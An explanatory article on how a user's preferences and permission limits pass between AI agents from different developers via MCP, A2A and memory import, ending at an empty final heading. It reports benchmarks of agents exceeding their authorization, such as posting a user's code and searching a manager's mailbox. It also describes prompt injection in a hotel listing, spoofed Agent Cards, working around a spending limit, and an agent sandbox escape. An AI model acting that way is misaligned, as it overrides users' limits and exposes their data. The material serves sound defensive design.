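# Carrying a user's preferences and permissions across AI agents from different developers

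## What a user hands over when one agent calls another

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and acts on the model's output through tools, such as a mail account or a payment service. Agents can also pass work to other agents, including ones that other companies build and run. The user usually deals only with the first agent, so her wishes and her limits on spending and disclosure have to reach agents she has no direct contact with.

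Take a user who asks an assistant from company A to book her a trip to a conference in Lisbon. She would like an aisle seat and no flight before 8:00. She also sets four limits:

- the whole trip may cost at most 600 euros;
- the assistant may read her calendar but not change it;
- only the airline may learn of her mobility condition;
- she must approve anything non-refundable before anyone buys it.

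Assistant A passes the booking to a travel agent from company B, which calls a hotel agent from company C. All three are software, and between them they use mail, calendar and payment tools.

### What is inside an agent

A language model takes in text and can only produce text. The ordinary code around it, which developers call the harness, carries out actions such as opening a calendar or paying for a room. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, testing an agent means testing the harness and the model together.

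Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, set out the working cycle. Their text is an Internet-Draft, a working document without the standing of a standard, by engineers from firms including OpenAI, AWS and Okta. The cycle runs as follows:

1. A user or another program gives the agent a request.
2. The harness sends the model the available context: the request, the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools and the results of earlier calls.
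3. The model returns output that selects a tool.
4. The harness calls the tool.
5. The harness adds the result to the context, and steps 2 to 5 repeat until the model or the agent's own code ends the task.

A tool is any outside function or service that the harness can call, and another agent may run it. Handing the trip to company B can look to assistant A much like querying a calendar.

The model reads all of this in its context window, the limited amount of text it can process in one call. The window holds the 600-euro limit along with the text of every web page and message the tools return.

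The model's final message is also only a claim about what happened. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that reports booking a flight, where the real outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A developer who runs the whole system can check the database, but assistant A may have only company B's report.

### Goal, preferences and permission limits

The user's goal is the result she wants, in this case a trip to the conference. Her preferences are things she would like but is willing to trade off. A permission limit restricts what anyone may do, spend or disclose for her, and no agent may trade it away.

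Suppose company B finds two packages, one for 590 euros that leaves at 7:30 and another for 640 euros that leaves at 9:15. The agent may propose the early flight or go back and ask, but it may not buy the later one. However, "no flight before 8:00" and "at most 600 euros" are worded similarly, and if anything the instruction about the flight sounds stricter. Only the user knows which one is flexible, and unless someone records that, company B's model has to guess.

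Zhou and Zhang (2026) define two more terms in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of methods for controlling what agents may do. A grant is the part of the user's authority that she lends to an agent under stated conditions. An approval is her explicit agreement to one sensitive operation or to a wider grant. They also distinguish the functions an agent can call from the actions it is permitted to take. For example, the calendar tool may include a function that deletes events even though the assistant has no permission to delete any.

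| The user's instruction | Kind | Can ordinary code check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a conference trip to Lisbon | Goal | Partly: code can confirm that a booking exists, but hardly that it suits her |
| Aisle seat, no flight before 8:00 | Preference | Yes, but a plain yes-or-no check leaves no room for a trade-off |
| At most 600 euros in total | Limit | Yes, if one count covers both flight and hotel |
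| Read the calendar, do not change it | Limit | Yes, if the calendar service offers read-only access |
| Only the airline learns of the mobility condition | Limit | Only if something tracks the information after an agent has read it |
| Approval before a non-refundable purchase | Limit | Yes, if payment waits for her answer and the fare's terms are clear |

The mobility condition is harder to handle. Taken literally, the limit prevents assistant A from simply including the condition in its message to company B, because company B would then learn it. Either assistant A tells the airline directly, or someone has to ask the user whether she meant to exclude the company that books the seat.

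### Two channels

The user's instructions can travel as text that a model reads. For example, assistant A sends company B a message with the destination, dates, budget and seat preference. Two open standards, MCP for tools and A2A for other agents, define how such exchanges work. Text can express almost any instruction, such as "an aisle seat, unless it means sitting at the back". But each model interprets the message anew and may shorten or reword it for the next. Stating a budget of 600 euros in the message also doesn't prevent a payment of 640.

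The other channel consists of credentials and rules that ordinary code checks. An access token is a credential that a service inspects before it allows a request. OAuth is the widely used standard for giving a program this kind of limited access. If the token permits only reading, the calendar service refuses a change, however the model interpreted the instructions. A payment service can also refuse any charge above a fixed sum. These checks are firm, but they cover only what someone has written in a form that code can compare.

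Kasselman and colleagues require that the model never have access to credentials, so that nobody can get it to disclose them. The model proposes a call and other software supplies the credential. The model can still propose a bad call, because it selects which operation the agent will attempt with the user's authority.

Somebody also has to turn the text into credentials and rules. In the draft, Kasselman and colleagues note that an agent typically receives its task in natural language, and they expect a planning step to turn the task into access requests, but they declare that process out of scope. The user's limits can easily be lost in this step. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but then issues a credential for sending mail in general. The mail service can correctly validate that credential and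 still deliver the summary to Bob. In the Lisbon case, a general permission to send mail would let an agent write about the mobility condition to the hotel as well as the airline.

### How the instructions go wrong

A user's limit can get lost without anyone misbehaving. For example, assistant A might write "600 euros in total", company B might shorten this to "budget 600", and company C might read that as the hotel budget. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found, in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, that a handoff can still mention a requirement while the next agent no longer treats it as binding.

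An agent can also receive all of the user's limits intact and still overstep them while pursuing the goal. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) uses trip planning as one of its examples, in which the agent should work out helpful steps, "but it should not invent new authority". Two recent benchmarks suggest that agents often act beyond the authority they were given.

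For *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. In one task, the user wants help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum. The agent posts her code there under her account, then reports the correct fix. The researchers left the forbidden action possible to see whether agents would hold back on their own. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents overstepped in 19.2%. The share was 19.1% among runs that completed the task, so completing the task is no sign that the agent stayed within bounds. These figures describe difficult situations without outside checks, since every task is based on a case where an agent had already gone wrong. The researchers' conclusion that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond what she authorized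 is therefore too strong.

Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave agents 648 tasks, each with an adequate permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside it. In one example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email already has the contact record it needs, but searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The models that completed at least 90% of their tasks exceeded their permissions in 43% to 61% of runs. The shortcut was seldom necessary, since at least one run succeeded without any breach in 86% of the tasks analysed. However, people who audited 20 of the tasks judged the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them, and the researchers describe the benchmark as a stress test and do not claim that it shows how often breaches happen in everyday use.

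The two studies disagree on whether more capable agents overstep more, but neither found that they overstep less. Cao and colleagues found that overstepping rose with task success, partly because weak models did too little to overstep. The most restrained model, Llama 4 Maverick, completed only 27% of its tasks. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation between task completion and overstepping, but three of their four models completed about 95% of tasks, so a correlation would have been hard to detect.

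The remaining danger comes from third parties. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file, tool result or message that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. For example, a hotel listing might contain an instruction for booking agents to include the guest's medical needs in every enquiry. When Company C's agent reads the listing for prices, that instruction enters the same context window as the user's limits.

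Zhang and colleagues compared 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the source of pressure and found that agents overstepped more often under ordinary, harmless pressure (23.5% of runs) than under malicious injection (17.6%). However, the injections were fixed in advance, and a real attacker can keep rewording a text until it works.

### The confused deputy

Manipulation of this kind exploits authority that a program holds legitimately. Norm Hardy, senior architect at Key Logic, described the problem in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. He illustrates it with "a nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

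Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. The staff gave the compiler permission to write to that directory so it could record usage statistics in a file there. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write to SYSX, and the billing information was lost.

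The compiler's code was correct when it was written, but in Hardy's account it became wrong when the compiler received its extra permission. From then on it "serves two masters", with some authority from the user who ran it and some from Tymshare, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. The staff added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify an object and authorize its use. With capabilities, the user would have handed the compiler one for her output file, and a user without access to the billing file could not have handed over a capability for it.

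Company B's travel agent is in the same position as Hardy's compiler. It may hold its own company's authority, such as an account with an airline, as well as authority the user has lent it through assistant A. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, applies Hardy's term "confused deputy" to agents that use a user's privileges through tools, and adds that broad or long-lived permissions make the problem worse.

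The comparison is limited, however, because the compiler's error involved one file name and a better design could prevent it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because they enforce no boundary between the instructions and data they read. David C doubts that anyone will fully fix this and advises developers to constrain the system's actions with ordinary code. Capabilities help by limiting what an agent can access, but an agent that rightly has access to both the mobility condition and a mail tool can still disclose the condition by email.

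### What changes at a company boundary

If company A ran all three agents, it could store the user's limits in one place and enforce them under one set of names. Agents run by different companies have no such shared store. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), A2A treats the called agent as opaque. The caller receives a description of the agent, an identifier for the task and the states the task passes through, but cannot see the agent's tools, memory, model or plan. This lets firms cooperate without exposing how their products work. But it also means assistant A cannot check whether the 600-euro limit is still in company B's context, and company B cannot look up the user's dislike of early flights in company A's memory.

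The agents also have no common administrator. Kasselman and colleagues observe that agents often need resources behind different authorization servers, the services that ask a user for consent and issue access tokens. If the user cancels the trip, company A can stop its own assistant at once. But to stop a hotel agent that already holds a token, company A needs help from whoever issued the token or runs the agent.

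The companies may define the same permission differently. Kasselman and colleagues leave the format of access policies to each deployment and advise against standardizing it within their framework, arguing that policies depend too much on local rules and risks. That is reasonable for a single firm, but it means company B may classify a fare with a steep cancellation fee as "refundable" when the traveller would have wanted to approve it first.

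Finally, the companies earn their money in different ways. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that ChatGPT may place ads below its answers on the Free and Go plans, Google runs ads with its AI Overviews, and Anthropic promises to keep Claude free of ads. A preference built into a recommendation is harder to notice than a labelled ad. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier experiment in which the developer's instructions to the model contained a mild hint about a sponsor, whose flight cost roughly twice as much as the alternative. Ten open-source models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of cases on average, and two older OpenAI models did so in 53.0%. When the user's message first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rates fell to 1.0% and zero, respectively. The Lisbon traveller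 never writes to company B, so assistant A would have to ask for the table on her behalf.

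## What the agent connection protocols carry and leave out

MCP and A2A define the format of the messages that assistant A exchanges with other companies' tools and agents. Neither has a standard field for the user's preferences or the limits she sets, so assistant A has to put them in whatever fields and free text the other side accepts.

Anthropic created MCP and Google created A2A, and both companies have since placed their protocols under neutral governance. Techzine reports that Google presented A2A in April 2025 and transferred it two months later to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects. In August 2026, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, the part of the Linux Foundation that already hosted MCP, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

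The projects' own adoption figures are large but hard to compare. In July 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) counted close to half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives a figure of over 400 million, a fourfold increase that year. Automated systems download software too, so neither figure measures how many people use MCP. For A2A, the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports backing from over 150 organizations and production use in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. Some of those organizations may support A2A without using it.

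### A tool call under MCP

The current MCP specification is the final version, dated 28 July 2026. Its maintainers published a release candidate in May, and guides based on that candidate can be wrong in details. For instance, the Model Context Protocol post on the candidate shows a server using the value `inputRequired` to ask for more information, but the final text, in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), uses `input_required`. Clients must treat any value they don't recognize as invalid.

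An MCP connection has a client, which is part of the agent's harness, and a server, which offers the tools. They exchange messages in JSON, a text format made up of named fields. The specification uses "must" for requirements and "should" for recommendations that a developer may depart from for good reason.

Suppose assistant A has found a flight for 340 euros, which leaves 260 for the hotel. It could search for a room with a tool that a booking company offers. Under the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the search runs as follows:

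1. The client asks the server for its list of tools.
2. For each tool, the server returns a name, a description in ordinary language and an input schema, which is a machine-readable list of the fields the tool accepts.
3. The harness adds these to the model's context, and the model picks a tool and fills in the fields.
4. The client sends the call.
5. The server returns a result, and the harness passes it to the model.

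The server's description of the hotel tool might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "search_hotels",
  "description": "Find available hotels in a city",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "city": { "type": "string" },
      "check_in": { "type": "string" },
      "nights": { "type": "integer" },
      "max_total_eur": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["city", "check_in", "nights"]
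  }
}
```

The client then sends:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_hotels",
    "arguments": {
      "city": "Lisbon",
      "check_in": "2027-03-09",
      "nights": 2,
      "max_total_eur": 260
    },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
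    }
  }
}
```

The server's answer repeats the number 7 so the client can match it to the call. It also contains the result, for example the text "Hotel Miradouro, 240 euros, non-refundable". A tool can also return structured fields, which must follow the server's schema if it has published one.

The 260 euros arrive as a number that ordinary code can compare with a price, but only because the booking company gave its tool a `max_total_eur` field. Without that field, assistant A would have to filter the results itself. The field only filters search results, and the message doesn't record that the user set 260 euros as a limit or that she must approve a non-refundable purchase. If the same server offers a booking tool, assistant A could then call it to book a room at 300 euros, and the call would be valid.

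A developer could add the limits under its own field name in `_meta`, the part of each request set aside for metadata. The two companies would then need a private agreement that the booking company will recognize that name and act on the limits.

MCP recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call and that the client show the user a tool's inputs before sending them. Because neither is required, a client can run every call without asking and still conform to the specification. A server can also stop partway through a call and return a question, such as whether the user accepts a non-refundable rate. The client then repeats the original call with the answer attached, but an answer of `accept` doesn't prove that a person read the question.

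Error messages can also weaken a limit. When a tool fails, the server can return the reason in a result marked `isError`, and the client should pass it to the model so that the model can correct a mistake, such as a mistyped date, and retry. But a refusal under a business rule has the same mark, and a model that reads "over the spending limit" might try to get around the limit, for example by booking each night separately.

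### What changes without sessions

In the previous version of MCP, from November 2025, a client opened a session by exchanging protocol versions and capabilities with the server. The server could then issue a session ID for the client to send with every later call. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both steps. Each request must now include the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and the server must not rely on earlier requests for context. The sample call in the maintainers' release announcement leaves both items out of its metadata, so a server that follows the final specification would have to reject it.

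The change makes large services easier to run, because any copy of a server can now answer any request. But the server won't automatically apply a limit set in one call to the next. A service that needs to keep something between calls, such as a shopping basket, returns an identifier that the model has to copy into later calls. The maintainers consider this better than a hidden session, because the model can read the identifier and use it across several tools. However, it adds to the text that the model has to reproduce exactly.

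The identifier alone should not give access to the basket. The specification describes it as "a name, not a capability", and the server should check on every call whether the caller may use the basket. Hardy preferred the opposite design, in which the reference itself authorizes the use. But some servers don't authenticate callers, so anyone who has the identifier can use the basket. Assistant A would then give company B access by mentioning the identifier in a message.

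The new version also makes some outside checks easier. Requests over the web must repeat the tool's name in their HTTP headers, the short lines before the main content, so a company can place a gateway between client and server that blocks `book_hotel` without reading the rest of the request. Server developers can mark other fields for the client to copy into the headers, including whole numbers such as `max_total_eur`. They should not mark personal data such as the mobility condition, because other machines along the route can read the headers.

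A server can also tailor its list of tools to the caller's permissions. For example, a calendar server can leave out the deletion tool when assistant A has read-only access. The server has to base this on credentials, which MCP handles through separate rules built on OAuth. A client's self-reported name is optional and unverified, so developers should not use it for security decisions.

### Agent Cards

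Assistant A could instead pass the hotel search to company B's travel agent through A2A. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires company B to provide an Agent Card, a JSON document that describes its agent. Assistant A can fetch the card from a standard location on company B's website, find it in a catalogue or be given its address in advance. The card must include the agent's name, a description, the addresses that accept requests and a list of skills, such as "hotel search". Company B can also state what credentials a caller needs and which company runs the agent, but neither is required.

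Each skill has an identifier, a description and tags. A2A does not standardize what skills mean, so, as Ghumare points out, choosing an agent for a task still takes a model's judgment or a routing table that the developer maintains. Two companies can both list "hotel search" when one only searches and the other also makes reservations.

Company B may sign its card. It converts the JSON to a standard form, so that the same content always produces the same text, and signs that text with its private key. Assistant A converts the card it received in the same way and checks the signature with company B's public key. If anyone has changed the card's content since company B signed it, the check fails.

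Ghumare describes a known attack in which the attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that the caller sends its work to the attacker. A signature helps only if assistant A knows which key belongs to company B. Otherwise the attacker can sign the false card with a different key. Signing is optional, and clients should verify a signature before they trust a card, but they don't have to. A valid signature also doesn't show whether company B will respect a budget.

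### The hotel search as an A2A task

To pass on the search, assistant A sends a message:

```json
{
  "message": {
    "messageId": "msg-41",
    "role": "ROLE_USER",
    "parts": [
      {
        "text": "Find a hotel in Lisbon for 9 to 11 March, at most 260 euros in total. Ask before booking anything non-refundable."
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

Company B can reply with a message, or with a task that tracks the work:

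```json
{
  "task": {
    "id": "task-880",
    "contextId": "ctx-12",
    "status": { "state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED" },
    "artifacts": [
      {
        "artifactId": "options-1",
        "parts": [{ "text": "Hotel Miradouro, 240 euros for two nights" }]
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

A message's parts can hold text, files, links or structured data, and the sender decides what to put in them. Company B creates the task, updates its state and returns the output as artifacts. By default, assistant A's request waits until the task ends or company B needs something, such as more information or an authorization. The artifact above is valid even though it omits that the room is non-refundable.

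The value `ROLE_USER` is misleading here because it marks a message from the client, which is assistant A, not the traveller. Company B can't tell from the value whether the traveller or assistant A's model wrote "at most 260 euros". When company B's agent then rewords the request for company C, that message is also labelled `ROLE_USER`.

Company B decides which messages to keep in the task's history and may leave out any that arrived before the task existed, so assistant A can't count on finding the user's limits there later. Assistant A may also miss status updates from company B if it loses its connection. If company B's agent mentions only in a status update that the rate is non-refundable, assistant A may never receive that information. Under the specification, developers should not rely on messages for critical information, and company B should return its results as artifacts.

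Later tasks can share the same context identifier, and company B's agent should use it to give relevant answers. But the agent may discard the earlier conversation under company B's policy, so it is safer for assistant A to repeat the budget with each task.

Version differences add a smaller risk. A2A 1.0 changed the message format, and a request without a version number counts as version 0.3. Ghumare notes that the official JavaScript kit reached 1.0 in July 2026, four months after the specification, so companies won't all switch at the same time.

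### The missing operation field

In the MCP call, `search_hotels` names the operation, but the A2A message has no equivalent. Assistant A uses the same `SendMessage` method to ask company B to search for a room, book one or cancel one, and company B's agent works out which from the text.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* explains why this matters for access control. The AGNTCY project develops identity software for agents, so it has an interest in filling the gap. Its software lets an administrator list by name the tools that an agent may call and require approval for some of them. The software checks the tool name in an MCP call against this list. It can't do the same for an A2A message, because the skills on the Agent Card have identifiers but the standard fields of a message don't include one.

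Checks on tool names work better, however, for tools that do one narrow thing, such as searching for hotels. A broader example in the MCP specification is a tool called `execute_sql`, which runs whatever database query the caller supplies, so permission to call it might cover reading one row or deleting a whole table.

Preferences and limits have the same problem as the operation. Assistant A could send the budget as structured data, with `max_total_eur` set to 260, but A2A doesn't define what that label means, and company B's agent may expect a different one. If assistant A instead adds a new field to the message itself, company B's software should ignore it, because the specification recommends ignoring unrecognized fields so that older and newer versions can work together. That is sensible for most fields, but a spending limit can be lost this way without causing an error.

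### Declaring the operation in an extension

A2A lets developers add fields through extensions. Company B lists the extensions it supports on its Agent Card, each with a unique identifier. Assistant A uses a request header to name the extensions it wants to use and puts their data in the message's metadata. In the specification's example, an extension adds the latitude and longitude to a request for nearby restaurants.

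AGNTCY suggests declaring the operation in the same way. For the hotel search, the metadata might contain:

```json
{
  "declared-operation-v1": {
    "skillId": "hotel-search",
    "actions": ["search"],
    "resources": ["hotels:lisbon"]
  }
}
```

The label on the second line stands in for the extension's full identifier. AGNTCY offers its version as an illustration, and no such extension is registered. A similar extension could hold the budget and the user's preferences in fixed fields.

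Company B may use the declaration only to narrow what assistant A was already allowed to do. Assistant A writes the declaration, so company B can't treat it as proof of permission. For example, assistant A's account might allow it to search but not to book. If company B accepted the word `book` in the metadata as permission, any caller could gain booking rights by writing it. Company B can safely accept `search` from a caller that is also allowed to book, because at worst it does less than it could have.

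AGNTCY adds that company B must still compare the declaration with the work its agent does. If the agent interprets "find a hotel" as a request to reserve one, company B should reject the message or pause the task and ask for authorization.

Assistant A can't insist on any of this, though. Only the called agent can mark an extension as required, which obliges the client to comply with it. If assistant A uses an optional extension that company B doesn't support, company B's agent should ignore the extension and continue with the request. Assistant A can avoid this by checking the card first and sending work only to agents that list the extension. Even then, it can't check whether company B enforces the restriction or whether company B's agent passes it on to company C.

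### The two protocols compared

In the table, "left open" means that the protocol leaves the matter to implementers, the developers who build software to the specification.

| Matter | MCP (2026-07-28) | A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the operation | Required, as the tool's name | No standard field; an extension may add one |
| Form of the input | Required: each tool has an input schema | Text, files, links and data permitted; no schema for a skill |
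| Preferences and limits | Left open: the tool's designer chooses the fields | Left open: the sender chooses the wording or uses an extension |
| Identity of the caller | Client's name recommended, but unverified | Server must authenticate requests by the methods it declares |
| Access control | Required; OAuth-based rules recommended for web connections | Required; the rules themselves are left open |
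| Trust in descriptions | Clients must distrust a tool's annotations unless they trust the server | Signed cards permitted; verification recommended |
| The user's confirmation | Recommended before sensitive operations | Permitted: an agent can pause a task to ask |
| Memory between requests | Server must not infer it; explicit identifiers permitted | Task identifiers required; how much history to keep is left open |

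### Why A2A leaves authorization out

The A2A specification leaves out access rules on purpose. It treats agents as "standard enterprise applications" and relies on the security methods companies already use for web services. The company running the called agent can use its own accounts and policies to decide which skills a caller may use and which data the agent may read. A2A is also meant to let agents cooperate without revealing their plans or tools, which would be hard to combine with common rules for individual actions.

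AGNTCY objects that existing methods usually tie authority to the agent rather than the task. An agent with an account at a hotel company can have the same access whether the user asked for a price or a reservation. The user's goal is in free text, so services further along can't check whether a call matches it.

As evidence, AGNTCY cites an OpenAI security test in which agents escaped their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This example is weak because the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, which a clearer statement of their task in a message would not have fixed.

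The objection is stronger in the hotel case. Each company needs to decide who may book a room, but they don't each need their own way of stating that a message asks for a booking. A shared field would leave the decision with company B and give its software something definite to check. The working draft of A2A that AGNTCY quotes makes each implementer responsible for defining how to identify an authorized operation, so companies B and C may define it differently. A standard field for a spending limit would be useful for the same reason. Preferences are harder to standardize because few fixed fields could express "an aisle seat, unless it means sitting at the back".

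## Moving memory and preferences from one assistant to another

The traveller may never have typed "aisle seat" for the Lisbon trip, because assistant A may have saved that preference from an earlier booking. If she switches to another company's assistant, the new one won't have it. In 2026 Anthropic and Google promoted tools for copying a user's saved details from one assistant to another, mostly as plain text. Plain text is adequate for a preference like the aisle seat, but it can easily lose the limit on who may learn of her mobility condition.

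### How assistants store what they know

Assistants store information about a user in three forms:

- Saved facts are short, separate entries, such as "prefers aisle seats".
- A summary is a longer description of the user that a model writes from many conversations and keeps revising.
- Searchable chat history consists of the conversations themselves, from which the assistant retrieves passages when they seem relevant.

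ChatGPT has used all three. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, it gained saved memories in April 2024 and, a year later, a background process that builds memory from past chats. A 2026 version also updates entries as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later becomes a note that she went. This keeps the memory current, but the entry is no longer in her own words. She can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, though it may omit details, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

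Anthropic replaced Claude's daily memory summary on 10 July 2026 with separate entries that Claude updates during conversations, according to its *Release notes*. Paid users can also ask Claude to search their past chats. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude doesn't store topics such as health by default, so it should remember the traveller's mobility condition only if she has turned on a setting for sensitive topics. ChatGPT may remember the condition if she mentions it.

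In both products, a memory entry can remain after the user deletes the chat it came from. If the traveller deletes the chat in which she explained her condition and who may know about it, the assistant may still remember the condition but not who may know.

### Importing memory by copy and paste

Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude* sets out the following steps:

1. The user starts an import in Claude's settings and copies a ready-made prompt.
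2. She pastes the prompt into her old assistant.
3. The old assistant writes a list of what it remembers about her.
4. She pastes the list into Claude.
5. Claude extracts what it considers the key information and stores it as separate entries, which she can review.

The prompt asks the old assistant for every stored memory and anything it has learned from past conversations. It tells the assistant to keep the user's own words where possible and not to summarize, group or omit entries. Each line should give the date the entry was saved, if available, and then its content. The assistant must end by saying whether the list is complete.

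That confirmation comes only from the model, which may not have had access to all its stored information. Engadget's *Here's how to switch from ChatGPT to Claude without losing any information* recommends switching ChatGPT to its Thinking mode to get a more thorough list, so the same memory can apparently produce lists of different quality. Claude then selects what to keep from the list. Anthropic describes imports as experimental and warns that Claude may drop personal details unrelated to work, which could include the aisle seat preference. The user can add missing details by hand.

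Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* describes nearly the same steps. The user pastes the old assistant's answer into Gemini, which creates a new chat from it and uses the details in later conversations. Google's prompt, as reproduced by 9to5Google, asks the old assistant to "sum up what you know about me", whereas Anthropic's prompt forbids summarizing.

To leave Claude, the user can copy her entries from the settings or ask Claude to write them out verbatim.

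### Chat-history files

Gemini also accepts a user's full chat history. She downloads a ZIP file from her old provider and uploads it, and Gemini lists the old conversations beside her new ones so she can search and continue them. Google limits each file to 5 GB and each user to five files a day, and processing can take up to a day.

A full history keeps details that a summary drops, including the traveller's statement that only the airline may know. But importing it to preserve that restriction would also give Google every other conversation in the file, and Google may use imported chats to improve its services, including by training models.

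According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, users can export a ZIP file with their conversations in JSON and a viewer for reading them. The file can take up to seven days to arrive, and the download link for an export requested in the settings expires after 24 hours. Users in Business, Enterprise and Healthcare workspaces can't export their own data this way. OpenAI says the export includes "chat history and other relevant account data" but doesn't specifically mention saved memories, whereas Anthropic says its exports include all memory data.

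Memory doesn't move automatically even between two ChatGPT accounts. A user can upload her exported conversations to a chat in the second account, but ChatGPT will use them only as reference material in that chat. OpenAI's *Transfer exported conversations between ChatGPT accounts* states that saved memories and custom instructions, the standing guidance a user writes for ChatGPT, do not transfer.

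### Launch dates and regions

Anthropic made memory available to free users on 2 March 2026, according to its release notes. The entry doesn't mention importing, but Engadget's *Anthropic brings memory to Claude's free plan* reports that Anthropic made importing easier the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026) is dated 3 March because its timestamp, 12:25 a.m., is in UTC, but it gives the launch day as Monday, which was 2 March.

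Google's tools began rolling out on 26 March, the same day as Sanglaji's (2026) launch post, *Make the switch*. Some reports give 27 March, probably because that is the date on Google's separate post for the Arab world, also called *Make the switch* (2026).

At launch, Google excluded business accounts, users under 18, and anyone in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* then announced both kinds of import for British users, on 29 April according to PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users*. Google's help page still listed all three regions as excluded on 30 April, but the UK rollout was due to take a couple of weeks, so the page may not have been updated yet. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* reports a wider European launch,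 and Heise's *Google expands Gemini in Germany with personalization features* confirms the import tool for Germany. Neither report makes clear whether Swiss users have it.

### What a text summary loses

Suppose the traveller once asked assistant A to arrange help at an airport and wrote: "I can't manage long flights of stairs. Tell the airline, but nobody else." After an import, the new assistant might store this:

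```text
[2026-05-12] - Has a mobility condition and needs step-free access
```

| Detail | In the original chat | In the imported entry |
|---|---|---|
| Source | She said it herself | Missing; the old assistant might have guessed it |
| Date | The day she said it | The day the old assistant saved it, if known |
| Setting | Arranging help at an airport | Missing |
| Who may be told | Only the airline | Missing |

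The new assistant now has a good reason to mention the condition to a hotel, because a helpful booking agent would ask about step-free access.

The restriction might survive, since Anthropic's prompt asks for standing instructions like "never do Y". But Claude stores imported information as separate entries, so the condition and the restriction could end up in different entries. An assistant that later looks up her hotel requirements might find the condition without the restriction.

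Claude might also leave out the condition entirely, because it excludes health information by default. The traveller would then have to explain the condition again, and the airline might not arrange any help until they did. That is inconvenient, but it doesn't disclose anything to the hotel.

### A shared store instead of a copy

A user can also keep her memory in one place that several assistants read through MCP. *A Life of Its Own* (2026), a study of AI companions, describes one such program, mcp-memory-service. It offers tools for storing and retrieving records, which each assistant's harness calls like any other tool. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) cites the memory company Mem0, which counted 21 agent frameworks with memory support. Their memory runs in a provider's cloud, on the user's own server or locally through MCP.

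With a shared store, the traveller can correct a fact once and every connected assistant will find the new version. Nobody has to summarize her memory to move it, either. As with other MCP tools, the developer chooses the fields, so a record could include the details that a text summary loses:

```json
{
  "content": "Cannot manage long flights of stairs",
  "source": "user",
  "stated_on": "2026-05-12",
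  "setting": "airport assistance",
  "may_tell": ["airline"]
}
```

The field names here are invented. An assistant that doesn't recognize `may_tell` could still read the content and repeat it to a hotel. The restriction would work only if every connected assistant interpreted the field the same way, or if the store withheld the record from requests about hotels.

Sharing a memory store also adds risks. In mcp-memory-service, the program that calls the store sets which account a record belongs to, so an error in that program could mix up two people's memories. If several assistants can write to the store, one assistant's mistake reaches all the others.

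### Proposals for a common format

Assistant memory has no adopted standard format. *memorywire* (2026) proposes one and reports that existing memory systems don't share a format. For example, Mem0 files records under a user's identifier, while Letta files archived memories under an agent's. Cognee gives each record an internal identifier, but its public function for adding data doesn't return it, so outside software can't delete a single record. The proposal would let any assistant use any memory store and let a person review each change before the store saves it.

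Portable AI Memory, another proposed format, is meant to work with the files that companies already export. Its *OpenAI / ChatGPT* guide explains how to convert ChatGPT's export, based on the files' structure in February 2026. OpenAI doesn't support the format and can change its files without notice, so a converter could stop working.

*Memory as Asset* (2026) proposes that users own their memory and grant agents controlled access to it, but finds that no existing system fully achieves this. The lack of a shared format already affects programmers. A developer who uses several coding agents on one project has to keep her preferences in separate memories and instruction files (*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents*, 2026).

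A common format would save developers the work of writing converters, but companies would still have to agree on what an entry such as "only the airline" covers.

### What portability law requires

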